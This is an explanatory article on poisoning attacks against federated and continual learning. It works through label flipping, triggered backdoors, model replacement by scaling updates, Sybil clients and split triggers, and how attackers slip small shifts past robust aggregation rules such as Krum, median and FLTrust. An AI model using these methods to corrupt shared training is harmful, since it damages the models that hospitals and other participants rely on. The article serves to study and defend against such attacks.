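# Data poisoning in federated learning and continual learning

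## How federated and continual training work, and what poisoning is

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. During training, a program runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) to reduce that error. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of those examples or their labels so that the normal training process harms the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when fake network traffic misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

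The simplest target for data poisoning is a dataset that someone collects once and then trains on. In federated learning, many parties train one shared model while each keeps its own data. In continual learning, training continues after the first model is finished, using data that did not exist at the start. People adopt both methods for reasons that have little to do with security, but both rule out some measures against poisoning that the owner of a fixed dataset can take.

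### Training on a fixed dataset

Suppose a company has a million labelled photographs on its own disks. Because it knows the total, it can work out what share each supplier contributed. Its staff can inspect any photograph and filter the collection before training. They can then save a fixed copy and record its cryptographic hash, so that they can detect later tampering. If the finished model doesn't work as intended, they can retrain without a suspect batch and compare the two models.

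Researchers have built methods that use each of these abilities. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early filter that tests each example separately and drops it if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. Other filters search for outliers, or group the examples by the model's internal representation of them and look for a small, separate cluster. After someone notices an attack in the deployed model, poison forensics traces it back to the training examples responsible.

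Deep Partition Aggregation, another defence in the NIST catalogue, splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote. Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, with 60 votes for "cat" and 39 for "dog". Each example that an attacker inserts lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Ten inserted examples could at worst make the result 50 to 49, and the answer would still be "cat". This guarantee holds only because somebody has all the examples and decides which part each one goes to.

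A fixed dataset isn't safe either. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that modern training data is too large and varied for checking every sample to be practical. Vassilev and colleagues report that filters are worse at catching small, stealthy attacks than attacks that control a large share of the data. They also report a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on) from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Retraining without a suspect batch can cost nearly as much as the original run.

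Still, when the owner of a fixed dataset misses an attack, the poisoned data remains in the files, so the owner can scan them again when a better filter is available.

### One round of federated averaging

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) describes federated learning as a way for several sources of data, "devices or entities", to train a shared model while the raw data stay where they are. Each source is called a client. A server coordinates the clients, and the standard rule for combining their work is federated averaging (FedAvg), which Google introduced. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of FedAvg as follows.

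The server holds the current model. It picks K clients at random from everyone enrolled and sends each of them a copy. A client loads the copy and trains it on its own data for a number of steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. When it has finished, the client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. That difference is its update, and the update is what travels back to the server. The server then computes

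new model = old model + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K

where uᵢ is the update from client i and the weight wᵢ is that client's share of all the examples held by the K clients in the round. The weights add up to one. The server sends the new model out, and the next round begins.

Suppose a parameter is 0.500 and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates for this parameter are +0.10, −0.02 and +0.03, the weighted sum is 0.010 − 0.006 + 0.018 = 0.022, and the parameter becomes 0.522. In a real model, the server does this for millions of parameters at once. It never sees the training examples, and in common implementations even the example counts come from the clients.

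Chen and colleagues note that each training round has a fixed length in clock time, so slow clients miss the deadline and others lose their connection before they can report. An investigator could repeat a past round exactly only if the same clients came back with the same data. All 14 federated platforms in their survey list FedAvg as an aggregation rule, but only three list any form of robust aggregation, meaning a rule designed to tolerate some malicious updates.

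Federated systems come in two sizes, which behave quite differently. Cross-device training uses huge numbers of phones or other consumer devices, and the best-known case is Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) states that all of Gboard's production language models that learn from user data are trained using federated learning with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit what the finished model can reveal about any one person.

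In cross-silo training, a few organisations train a model together. Four US cancer centres launched the Cancer AI Alliance to study their patients' records without pooling them. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, reports eight pilot projects on the alliance's platform. One aims to predict which patients need early radiation to prevent fractures from cancer in the bones. Researchers choose a model structure using Fred Hutch's data, then send the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70% of its de-identified data and returns the parameters, which a central location merges and sends out again. The remaining 30% is used to test the result. According to Dana-Farber, another member, the centres' data together cover more than a million patients.

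A second cancer network is at an earlier stage. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is paying four centres in 2026 to federate adapters for MedGemma, a medical language model from Google. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a site trains while the large model stays unchanged. The membership rules are still being developed, and NCI's *Federated Learning* mentions a member agreement that the sites have been working on and bylaws in progress.

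A participant's influence depends partly on how many others take part. If a round includes 1,000 phones with equal amounts of data, each has a weight of 0.1%, and the server may not pick a given phone again for a long time. If four hospitals have equal amounts of data, each has a weight of 25% and may take part in every round. But the hospitals are known institutions with legal departments and signed contracts, while a phone may belong to anybody.

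### Continual learning and forgetting

In continual learning, a model keeps training as new data arrive, so the dataset is never complete. Researchers usually study this as a sequence of tasks. For example, a model learns to recognise ten kinds of animal, then ten kinds of vehicle, and has to remain good at both. Deployed systems more often receive a stream of data with no marked boundaries between tasks, as when a spam filter keeps adjusting to new mail. Federated learning is also continual when clients keep gathering new data.

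The central difficulty in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. For example, a toy model with a single parameter w might have error (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1. Training on B afterwards brings w to 3, and the error on A rises from 0 to 4 because the second run minimizes only the error on B.

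There are three families of remedy, and the toy model can show each of them at work. The first is replay: keep a small store of old examples, the replay buffer, and mix them into later training. With A and B in equal parts, w settles at 2 and the error is 1 on each task. (A large network has many parameters to spread the conflict over, so replay can do much better there than this forced compromise.)

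Another family of methods stores no examples and penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. In the toy model, the second stage would minimise (w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 3, w stops at 1.5, where the error on A is only 0.25 but the error on B is 2.25. In a real network, each parameter has its own penalty, proportional to its estimated importance for the earlier tasks, so parameters that mattered little for task A can still change freely to fit task B. Elastic weight consolidation is the classic method of this type.

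The remaining option is to give each task its own parameters. The toy model would store w = 1 for A and w = 3 for B, with no error on either. However, the model grows with every task, and many designs can't produce an output until the input's task has been identified.

These remedies differ in how much they help someone investigate poisoning. A replay buffer stores actual examples that a person can inspect. Penalty methods store importance values, but nobody can tell from those values whether the data behind them were clean. Reserving parameters for one task at least narrows the search if that task starts to go wrong.

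### Kinds of poisoning and how researchers measure them

An attacker can corrupt training in two ways. Data poisoning changes the examples or labels but leaves the training procedure alone. For example, if someone at a clinic relabels photographs of malignant moles as benign, the clinic's computer trains on them as usual and produces a harmful update. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update directly. A malicious client in the three-client example above could skip training and report +5.0 for the parameter, a number that no reasonable dataset would have produced.

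Data poisoning can affect any kind of machine learning, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in supply chains, where a supplier may tamper with a model before handing it over. Federated learning is exposed to model poisoning because the client runs the training. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that a client controls the local data, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the objective. A client can also combine the two attacks by training on poisoned examples and then altering the resulting update before sending it.

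Poisoning attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general. In an early example from the NIST catalogue, attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages, until it was of little use. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice because the model's accuracy drops on ordinary tests.

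A backdoor leaves a model's ordinary accuracy mostly intact. BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, added a small patch, called the trigger, to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The model learned to associate the patch with that class, so it put any image with the patch there while still classifying normal images correctly. A trigger can also be an everyday object. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition. Other targeted attacks use no trigger and make the model wrong about a few particular inputs without affecting the rest.

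The usual measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If a tester puts the patch on 1,000 images from other classes and the model assigns 940 of them to the attacker's class, the rate is 94%. The rate means little without the accuracy on clean images, since a model that put every image into the attacker's class would score 100% but be easy to spot as faulty. For untargeted attacks, the natural measure is the fall in overall accuracy compared with a run that had no attacker.

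For damage to a continual learner, researchers use backward transfer. It compares the accuracy on each earlier task at the end of training with the accuracy right after the model learned that task:

backward transfer = average of (final accuracy on task i − accuracy on task i just after learning it), over every task except the last

Suppose a model learns three tasks. It scores 90% on the first and 88% on the second just after learning each, then 70% and 82% after learning the third. The changes are −20 and −6 points, so backward transfer, their average, is −13 points. Negative values mean forgetting. But a continual learner forgets even without an attack, so −13 is evidence of one only if the same learner would have lost clearly less on clean data. Because backward transfer is an average, it can also hide the complete loss of one task among twenty.

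### Three questions about the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can influence it. In training, an attacker does this through the training signal, which is anything that changes the parameters, whether an example, a label or an update. We can describe this attack surface well enough to compare very different systems by asking who can write to the training signal, how often they can write, and who can check what they wrote.

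The people who supply or label the data determine what the fixed dataset contains. That group can be large. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. But contributions end on a known date, when the copy is frozen, and the owner can then check the data as often as time and budget allow.

In cross-device federated learning, anyone who controls an enrolled device can send a model update each time the server selects that device. The server can examine the update unless cryptography hides it, but it can never examine the data used to compute it.

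The cancer alliance has four centres that know each other, and each can influence training in every round of a project. Each centre can inspect only its own records. The 30% of records held back for testing provide a partial shared check, because a model that had become generally worse would score badly at every honest centre. A backdoor would probably pass this check, because the honest centres' records are unlikely to contain its trigger.

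When a model trains on a live stream, the public may be able to supply its training data. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several large efforts to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, which Google was continuously updating on newly received mail. The attackers only needed to be able to send email, and they could do it every day. Unlike a federated server, the operator of such a filter can read the incoming data. But the operator has to check mail as fast as it arrives, and honest mail changes too, so last month's messages are an unreliable standard for judging this month's.

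## What malicious clients can do in a single round

A malicious client that poisons only its data is limited to the updates that ordinary training on that data produces, but one that poisons its update directly can send any list of numbers of the right length, because a server that runs plain FedAvg will average it in.

### Poisoned data and honest training

The simplest way to poison data is label flipping. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the targeted version, in which the attacker relabels every example of a source class in its own data as a target class, such as cats as dogs, without changing the images. It then trains for the usual number of passes and sends the resulting update. Over several rounds, the shared model starts to classify cats as dogs. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists two other versions.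 One gives each example a random label, and the other reverses the order of the classes, so that with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 2 becomes class 7.

A client can also plant a backdoor with data alone, by adding a trigger to some of its images and changing their labels. In both cases the client computes its update normally, so the update is usually not much larger than an honest one. The server then multiplies the update by the client's weight. If one of ten equally weighted clients is malicious, nine tenths of the average still comes from honest clients. One round of such training seldom achieves much, so the attacker has to repeat it in later rounds.

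### Why a plain average has no protection

Suppose n clients have equal weights and the current model is G. After the round, the model is

new model = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

If client n is malicious and wants the new model to be X, it can set the left side to X and solve for its own update:

uₙ = n(X − G) − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

The attacker doesn't normally know the honest clients' updates, but late in training these are small and partly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and send n(X − G). Because the formula applies to every parameter at once, X can be any model with the same architecture as G, including one that the attacker has trained separately to contain a backdoor.

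In a simple example, a server averages updates from ten clients to train a model with a single parameter, now at 1.0. Nine honest clients send +0.1, and the attacker, who wants the parameter to be 3.0, sends 10 × (3.0 − 1.0) = 20. The updates add up to 20.9 and average 2.09, so the parameter becomes 3.09. The attacker overshoots by 0.09 because it ignored the honest clients' updates. If the server had clipped every update to at most 0.5, the parameter would have become 1.14. If it had used the median instead of the mean, the parameter would have become 1.1, the same as with ten honest clients.

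If clients have different weights, a client with weight w must send about (X − G)/w. A hospital with a quarter of the data must multiply X − G by four, and a phone with a thousandth of the data must multiply it by a thousand. If the server doesn't verify how many examples each client has, a client can get a larger weight by overstating its count.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this algebra to design an attack called model replacement. Many servers also multiply the average by their own learning rate η, so Zhang and colleagues give the scaling factor as n/η. Clients usually don't know n or η and have to estimate the factor by trial and error.

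The drawback for the attacker is size. In the example, its update is 200 times as large as an honest one, and anyone who looked at the individual updates would notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore changed what the malicious client trains for. Its training objective became

α × (error on clean and backdoored examples) + (1 − α) × (how abnormal the model looks)

with α setting the balance between the two. For the second term they used the angle between the malicious model's parameters and those of a normal one. The client scales up the result only after this training.

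Bhagoji and colleagues studied a similar attack at about the same time. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) credits them with first showing that one malicious client could manipulate its updates to make the global model misclassify inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues' basic method also boosted the client's update. In a stealthier version, called alternating minimisation, the client alternates between training for the misclassification and training to keep its update close to a benign one. This version needs no access to other clients' updates, but it assumes that all clients have similar data.

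### Split triggers, rare inputs and fake clients

An attacker with several clients can divide a backdoor among them. Suppose the full trigger is a pattern of four short bars in the corner of an image. Each malicious client trains on images with only one bar, all labelled with the target class. The server combines what the clients have learned when it averages their updates, and the attacker later uses all four bars to activate the backdoor. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, the clients also scale up their updates.

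In a rare-input backdoor, also called an edge-case backdoor, the attacker mislabels inputs that could occur naturally but almost never appear in anyone's training or test data, so the attack doesn't need an artificial pattern. One version mixes standard images of handwritten digits with mislabeled digits from historical documents, which are noisier and more varied in style. Honest clients have hardly any such examples, so their training does little to correct the error, and an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal it. To keep its update small, the malicious client can pull its model back to within a fixed distance of the global model as it trains.

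A Sybil is one of many fake clients run by a single attacker. If m of the n clients are Sybils, each has to send only about n(X − G)/m. With four Sybils among the ten clients in the example, each could send 5 instead of 20. If there were six and each sent +2.0, the median would be 2.0 and the parameter would land exactly on 3.0. A rule that ignores extreme values, such as the median, therefore fails once the attacker controls a majority of the clients.

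How easily an attacker can add fake clients, or Sybils, depends on who controls enrolment. Inventing a cancer centre would be difficult, but creating fake online accounts is much easier. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. Sybils can be detected when they behave alike, so the FoolsGold defence looks for clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction. It assumes, as Sameera and colleagues put it, that malicious clients tend to produce similar updates. Splitting a trigger among the Sybils gives each one different data, which should make their updates less similar.

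### How much weaker is poisoned data?

A client that may send anything is called Byzantine, a term from the study of unreliable computer networks. A Byzantine client can always imitate one with poisoned data by computing and sending the update that the data would give. A client that can only poison its data may not be able to imitate every Byzantine client. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical neural network. Many possible updates may therefore have no image that produces them.

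Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that sending false updates and supplying false data are equivalent attacks in personalised federated learning, where each client keeps its own model and a penalty ties it to the shared one. They assumed that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), that the server's learning rate is constant, and that a client that supplies enough honest data will eventually get the model those data describe. They considered only attacks in which the malicious update settles to a fixed value. Under these conditions, a client that can drive the shared model to a chosen target with false updates can get as close to that target as it likes with a false dataset.

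As an intermediate step, the proof shows that a client can reproduce a settled false update by pretending to have a particular local model. The client can then make the system learn that model by supplying enough invented inputs, labeled as the model would label them.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 60,000 images between them, and the attacker added 2,000. The resulting model labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with every 9 labelled as a 0. But the 2,000 images had pixel values that no real image can have, and an equally effective attack with valid pixels needed far more data. The theory also doesn't cover deep neural networks unless all layers but the last are frozen.

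A second result concerns the best possible defence. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether protecting a system against Byzantine clients is overkill if the real threat is only bad data. They assumed that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, that the loss is smooth and gets steeper away from its minimum, and that there are limits on the noise in the gradients and on how much honest clients differ. With f malicious clients out of n, they proved that in the worst case no training method of the usual gradient-based kind can push the error below the order of

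(f/n) × (ζ²/μ)

even if the malicious clients only poison their data. Here ζ² measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another, and μ how steep the loss is. They then showed that a known robust method reaches an error of the same order against fully Byzantine clients. A defence built for the stronger attacker therefore gives up nothing, in this worst-case sense, against the weaker one.

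The lower bound holds because the server can't tell whether a few clients reporting unusual data are malicious or an honest minority, so any decision it makes will be wrong in one of the two cases. The same work also compares poisoning all the data of a few clients with poisoning a few examples at every client. If a fraction b/m of each client's examples is poisoned, the error is of the order (b/m) × (σ²/μ), where σ² is the variation within a client's own data. Clients usually differ a good deal from one another, so corrupting whole clients is generally more harmful for the same total amount of poisoned data.

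These results are about how well training fits the honest clients' data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied performance on new data and found that Byzantine clients can do more damage there. They measured stability: the most that the loss on any input can change when someone replaces a single honest training example. A model that depends heavily on one example may do much worse on data it hasn't seen. For convex, smooth losses whose gradients have a maximum size, and a robust rule that averages the n − f updates that agree best, the malicious clients add instability in proportion to

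- f/(n − f) if they poison their data, and
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) if they are Byzantine and make up a third or more of the clients.

With 5 malicious clients out of 15, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1. With 7, they equal 0.875 and about 2.6.

The construction behind the second formula shows where the extra power comes from. Let C be the largest gradient that any example can produce. Of 15 clients, five honest ones send +C, five honest ones send −C, and five Byzantine ones send +2C. The server keeps the ten updates with the smallest spread, which are the five Byzantine updates and the five honest ones at +C. Their average is 1.5C, while the honest average is zero. Poisoned data can't produce an update above C. The Byzantine clients also observe the other clients' updates. If one honest example changes, they switch to values so large that the server discards them and trains on the honest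 updates alone. Changing one example therefore produces a very different model. Clients with poisoned data can't make this switch, because their data is fixed before training begins.

Boudou and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the earlier work, because the 2022 equivalence applies to plain averaging and the 2024 result is about fitting the training data. They don't prove that the gap grows in the same way when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, which is surely the more common situation. In their simulation with 15 clients, Byzantine attacks were worse than poisoning at every number of attackers from one to seven, but for the smaller numbers the difference may be only a constant factor. The assumption that a poisoner fixes its data in advance also favors the defender. In federated learning nobody else sees a client's data, so the client can change them before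 every round.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested an attacker of that kind on neural networks, which the convex theory doesn't cover. At each training step, the attacker computed a harmful update and searched for images whose gradient was as close as possible to that update. It knew the model's current parameters and had some data similar to the victim's, but it couldn't see the honest contributions. Under plain averaging and the basic form of gradient descent, poisoned images making up 1% of the data at each step were enough to ruin three out of four training runs.

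The result changed when the victim used Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of each step. Harmful updates sent directly at the 1% level still reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Poisoned images could not do that even at 20%, but they lowered the best accuracy from 67% to around 62% and made the model take 17 to 34 passes over the data to reach it, instead of four. Data poisoning can occasionally match a direct attack on a neural network, but it is less reliable and depends on details of the training algorithm. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies a more restricted attacker, who can change only a limited share of the labels in each round. The attacker picks the labels whose change turns the gradient furthest from the honest direction. The paper's analysis covers a simple linear classifier.

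### A data-only attack from 2026

Most people who poison data would use simpler methods than solving an optimisation problem at every step. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) measured what such methods achieve against plain FedAvg. They started with an image model that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients with heterogeneous data then trained only its last layer (12,810 of about 971,000 parameters) for 50 rounds. All ten took part in every round, and the malicious ones changed only their data.

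In the label-flipping attack, each malicious client relabelled all its images of circles as doughnuts. In the backdoor attack, it added a small white pattern to the corner of 20% of its images, all from the other nine classes, and labelled those as doughnuts. The success rates after 50 rounds were as follows.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Success of label flipping | Share of all images with the trigger | Success of backdoor |
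|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Five malicious clients had half of the total weight, but their label flipping had no effect. A group of three was more effective because of the data they happened to hold. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients again for each run, and the group of three had nearly two thirds of all the circles, while the group of five had about a fifth. Averaging works roughly as if the server had pooled everyone's data, so the model keeps classifying circles correctly until most circles in the pool have the wrong label.

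Honest clients' updates did not counteract the backdoor, because none of those clients had images with the pattern and a contradictory label. The backdoor's success rose steadily with the share of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.8 points. Even so, the backdoor had almost no effect in 50 rounds when one client in ten was malicious, whereas model replacement needs one malicious client and one round.

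This setting probably understates the danger of the backdoor. Because the other layers were frozen, the model could only use features it already had and couldn't learn new ones to detect the pattern. The success rate was also still rising when training stopped, from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds with five malicious clients. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

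Untargeted poisoning with data alone is also fairly weak on easy tasks. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 clients, of which the server picked 20 at random in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients trained an image generator on their own data, then replaced that data with subtly damaged copies that kept the original labels. When 30% of clients did this and all clients had similar data, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. Plain label flipping lowered it to 72.9%, so the generator added little. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer examples of each, the generated images lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 37.3%, and label flipping lowered it to 46.7%.

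## Filtering suspicious updates, and why differences between honest clients limit it

A server that can see each client's update doesn't have to average them all equally. But Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a weighted average with any fixed, non-zero weights is as vulnerable to a single Byzantine client as the plain average. A robust aggregation rule has to compare the updates with one another, or with something else the server trusts, before deciding how much each of them counts.

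Suppose seven clients send updates for a single parameter. Five are honest and send +0.08, +0.10, +0.11, +0.14 and +0.17, which average 0.12. Two attackers send +20 and +3.43. The plain average of all seven is 3.43.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers working together can defeat a server that chooses the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. In the example above, one attacker sends +20, which pulls the average of the seven updates away from the honest group, and the other sends exactly that average, +3.43. The server chooses +3.43 because no point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the updates than their average.

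Krum, the rule they proposed instead, scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the most that the server assumes are malicious. More distant updates don't affect the score. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score uses three neighbours. The update +0.11 gets the lowest score, 0.0019, while +3.43 scores more than 32.

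Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it can tolerate attackers only up to slightly less than half of the clients, and the server has to choose f in advance. Tolerating even one attacker takes at least five participants, and the Cancer AI Alliance has only four centres. For larger groups, Krum takes little computation. Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching for the most tightly packed group of n − f updates, but with 20 attackers among 100 clients there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups, whereas Krum needs only the 4,950 distances between pairs of updates.

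The drawback is that Krum discards every update but one. In a round with 100 clients, 99 updates go unused, and the result is as noisy as one client's training. A variant called Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners often prefer it because it does better in experiments, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their error bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than their bounds for Krum, and are better in realistic conditions.

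### Median and trimmed mean

Some rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value the clients sent for each parameter, which is +0.14 in the example. The trimmed mean removes the k largest and the k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 2, it removes both attackers' values and the honest +0.08 and +0.10, leaving three values that average +0.14.

Both rules need an honest majority. The trimmed mean also needs k to be at least the number of attackers, whereas the median has no such setting. The median uses only the middle value (or the middle two) for each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards 2k values. Because both rules select values separately for each parameter, they may discard a client's value for one parameter and keep its value for the next, and the combined update may not resemble any client's update.

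A server that ignored all updates and always answered zero would be immune to attack, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out, but it would learn nothing. They therefore asked how accurate a robust method can be. Suppose n clients hold s examples each, all from the same distribution, and a fraction α of the clients is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, they proved that no method can push the error below the order of

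(α + 1/√n)/√s

Under certain conditions on the gradients, the trimmed mean achieves this order. The median does too if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients. With 100 clients, 400 examples each and 10% attackers, the expression is (0.1 + 0.1)/20 = 0.01, twice its value without attackers. The increase is modest, but the formula leaves out the number of parameters and assumes that honest clients all have the same kind of data.

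### Norm clipping and FLTrust

Norm clipping keeps every update but limits its length. The server chooses a threshold M and replaces each update u with

u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. An update shorter than M stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length M without changing direction. With M = 0.2, the seven clients' average becomes 0.143. The formula makes no assumption about the number of attackers, but their influence grows with it, since m attackers among n equally weighted clients can contribute up to mM/n to the average. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows M and always stays within it. The same work also considers adding a little random noise after clipping, less than a formal privacy guarantee would need.

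Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. This stops the model replacement attack, which relies on very large updates, but a poisoned update of ordinary size passes through unchanged.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FLTrust* that all rules of this kind suffer from the server having no trusted client to judge the others by. In FLTrust, the server collects its own small, clean dataset, trains on it every round as a client would, and uses the resulting update as a reference. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

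Suppose the server's update in FLTrust is (1, 0) for two parameters. One client sends (2, 0), which points the same way and gets a score of 1. Another sends (3, 4) and gets 0.6, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's. An attacker sends (−10, 0), which points the opposite way and gets zero. FLTrust rescales the two remaining updates to the length of the server's, giving (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their average weighted by score is (0.85, 0.30). FLTrust discards every update that points more than 90 degrees away from the server's, and it ignores the lengths of the clients' updates.

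FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. Cao and colleagues report that, with fewer than 100 clean examples and 40% to 60% of the clients malicious, it trained models as accurate as those plain FedAvg trains without attackers. The attackers knew about FLTrust and tuned their updates against it. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 4% even when 60% of the clients colluded.

### Why distance reveals little in a large model

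A malicious update that stays within the normal scatter of honest updates can't do much harm in a model with one parameter, but it can in a model with millions. Suppose each honest update equals the true average plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters. For one parameter, the squared difference between two honest updates averages 2σ². Adding this up over d parameters and taking the square root gives a distance of about σ√(2d).

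Now an attacker sends the true average shifted by σ in every parameter. In each parameter, this malicious update differs from an honest one by σ minus the honest client's noise. The square of that difference averages σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the distance between the two updates is again about σ√(2d). In a model with a million parameters, any two honest updates are about 1,414σ apart, and the malicious update is about as far from each of them.

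The malicious shift is harmful because it is 1,000σ long and points in one direction, so averaging doesn't cancel it when several attackers share it. Each honest update is also about 1,000σ from the true average, but in a random direction, so averaging 20 of them reduces the error to about 224σ.

Krum can even select a malicious update over honest ones. Suppose that five of 25 clients send the same shifted update, and each update's score is the sum of squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. An honest update is about equally far from all the others, so it scores 18 × 2dσ² = 36dσ². Each malicious update has four identical copies at distance zero and 14 other neighbours, so it scores 14 × 2dσ² = 28dσ². The server picks a malicious update because its score is lower, and this can happen in many rounds.

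Blanchard and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it holds only when the true gradient is long compared with the noise. For 25 clients and five attackers, the gradient must be longer than about 11.3σ√d, which makes its typical entry over eleven times the noise in that entry. Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, though halving σ takes four times as many. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as training nears its end, so the condition eventually fails anyway.

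*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes a related weakness of distance filters, which can't distinguish a small disagreement in every parameter from a very large one in a single parameter. An attacker allowed a total deviation of 1,000σ could put all of it in one parameter. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum to select a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to the median. This removes the single large value, but it requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the clients can be malicious. Bulyan can still miss a shift of one σ in every parameter, because each value stays within the normal range.

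The median and trimmed mean have the same difficulty because they treat each parameter separately. If a fraction ε of the clients is malicious and the only assumption is a limit σ on the noise in any direction, the error of these methods on a model with d parameters can be of the order σ√(εd), according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The best possible error is of the order σ√ε, so for a million parameters the gap is a factor of about 1,000 in the worst case.

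Looking for shared directions works better, because the noise in each honest update points in a different direction, while five identical shifts line up. A defence called DnC takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and removes the clients that lie furthest along it. In the 25-client example, the attackers' shared direction would stand out, but a lone attacker's shift would not, because it is no larger than the noise in an honest update.

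Zhang and colleagues measured the harm a small shift can do by testing a well-known attack, A Little Is Enough, which sets the shift from the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. On handwritten digits, with clients that sent one gradient per round, the attack lowered accuracy, averaged over the defences, from 96.9% to 88.7% when all clients had similar data and from 93.7% to 31.6% when their data were heterogeneous. Updates from heterogeneous clients are more spread out, so a larger shift can go unnoticed. The attack did almost nothing on CIFAR-10, where the standard formula made the shift too small, so an attacker would have to tune the shift for each task.

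### When honest clients disagree

Better statistics can remove some of the damage from noise, but they can't resolve a real disagreement between clients. Suppose five clients send updates of +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1. The mean is 0.2 and the median is +1. If the two clients that sent −1 are attackers, the right answer is +1. If they are honest clients with rare data, the right answer is 0.2, and using the median leaves out two fifths of the participants.

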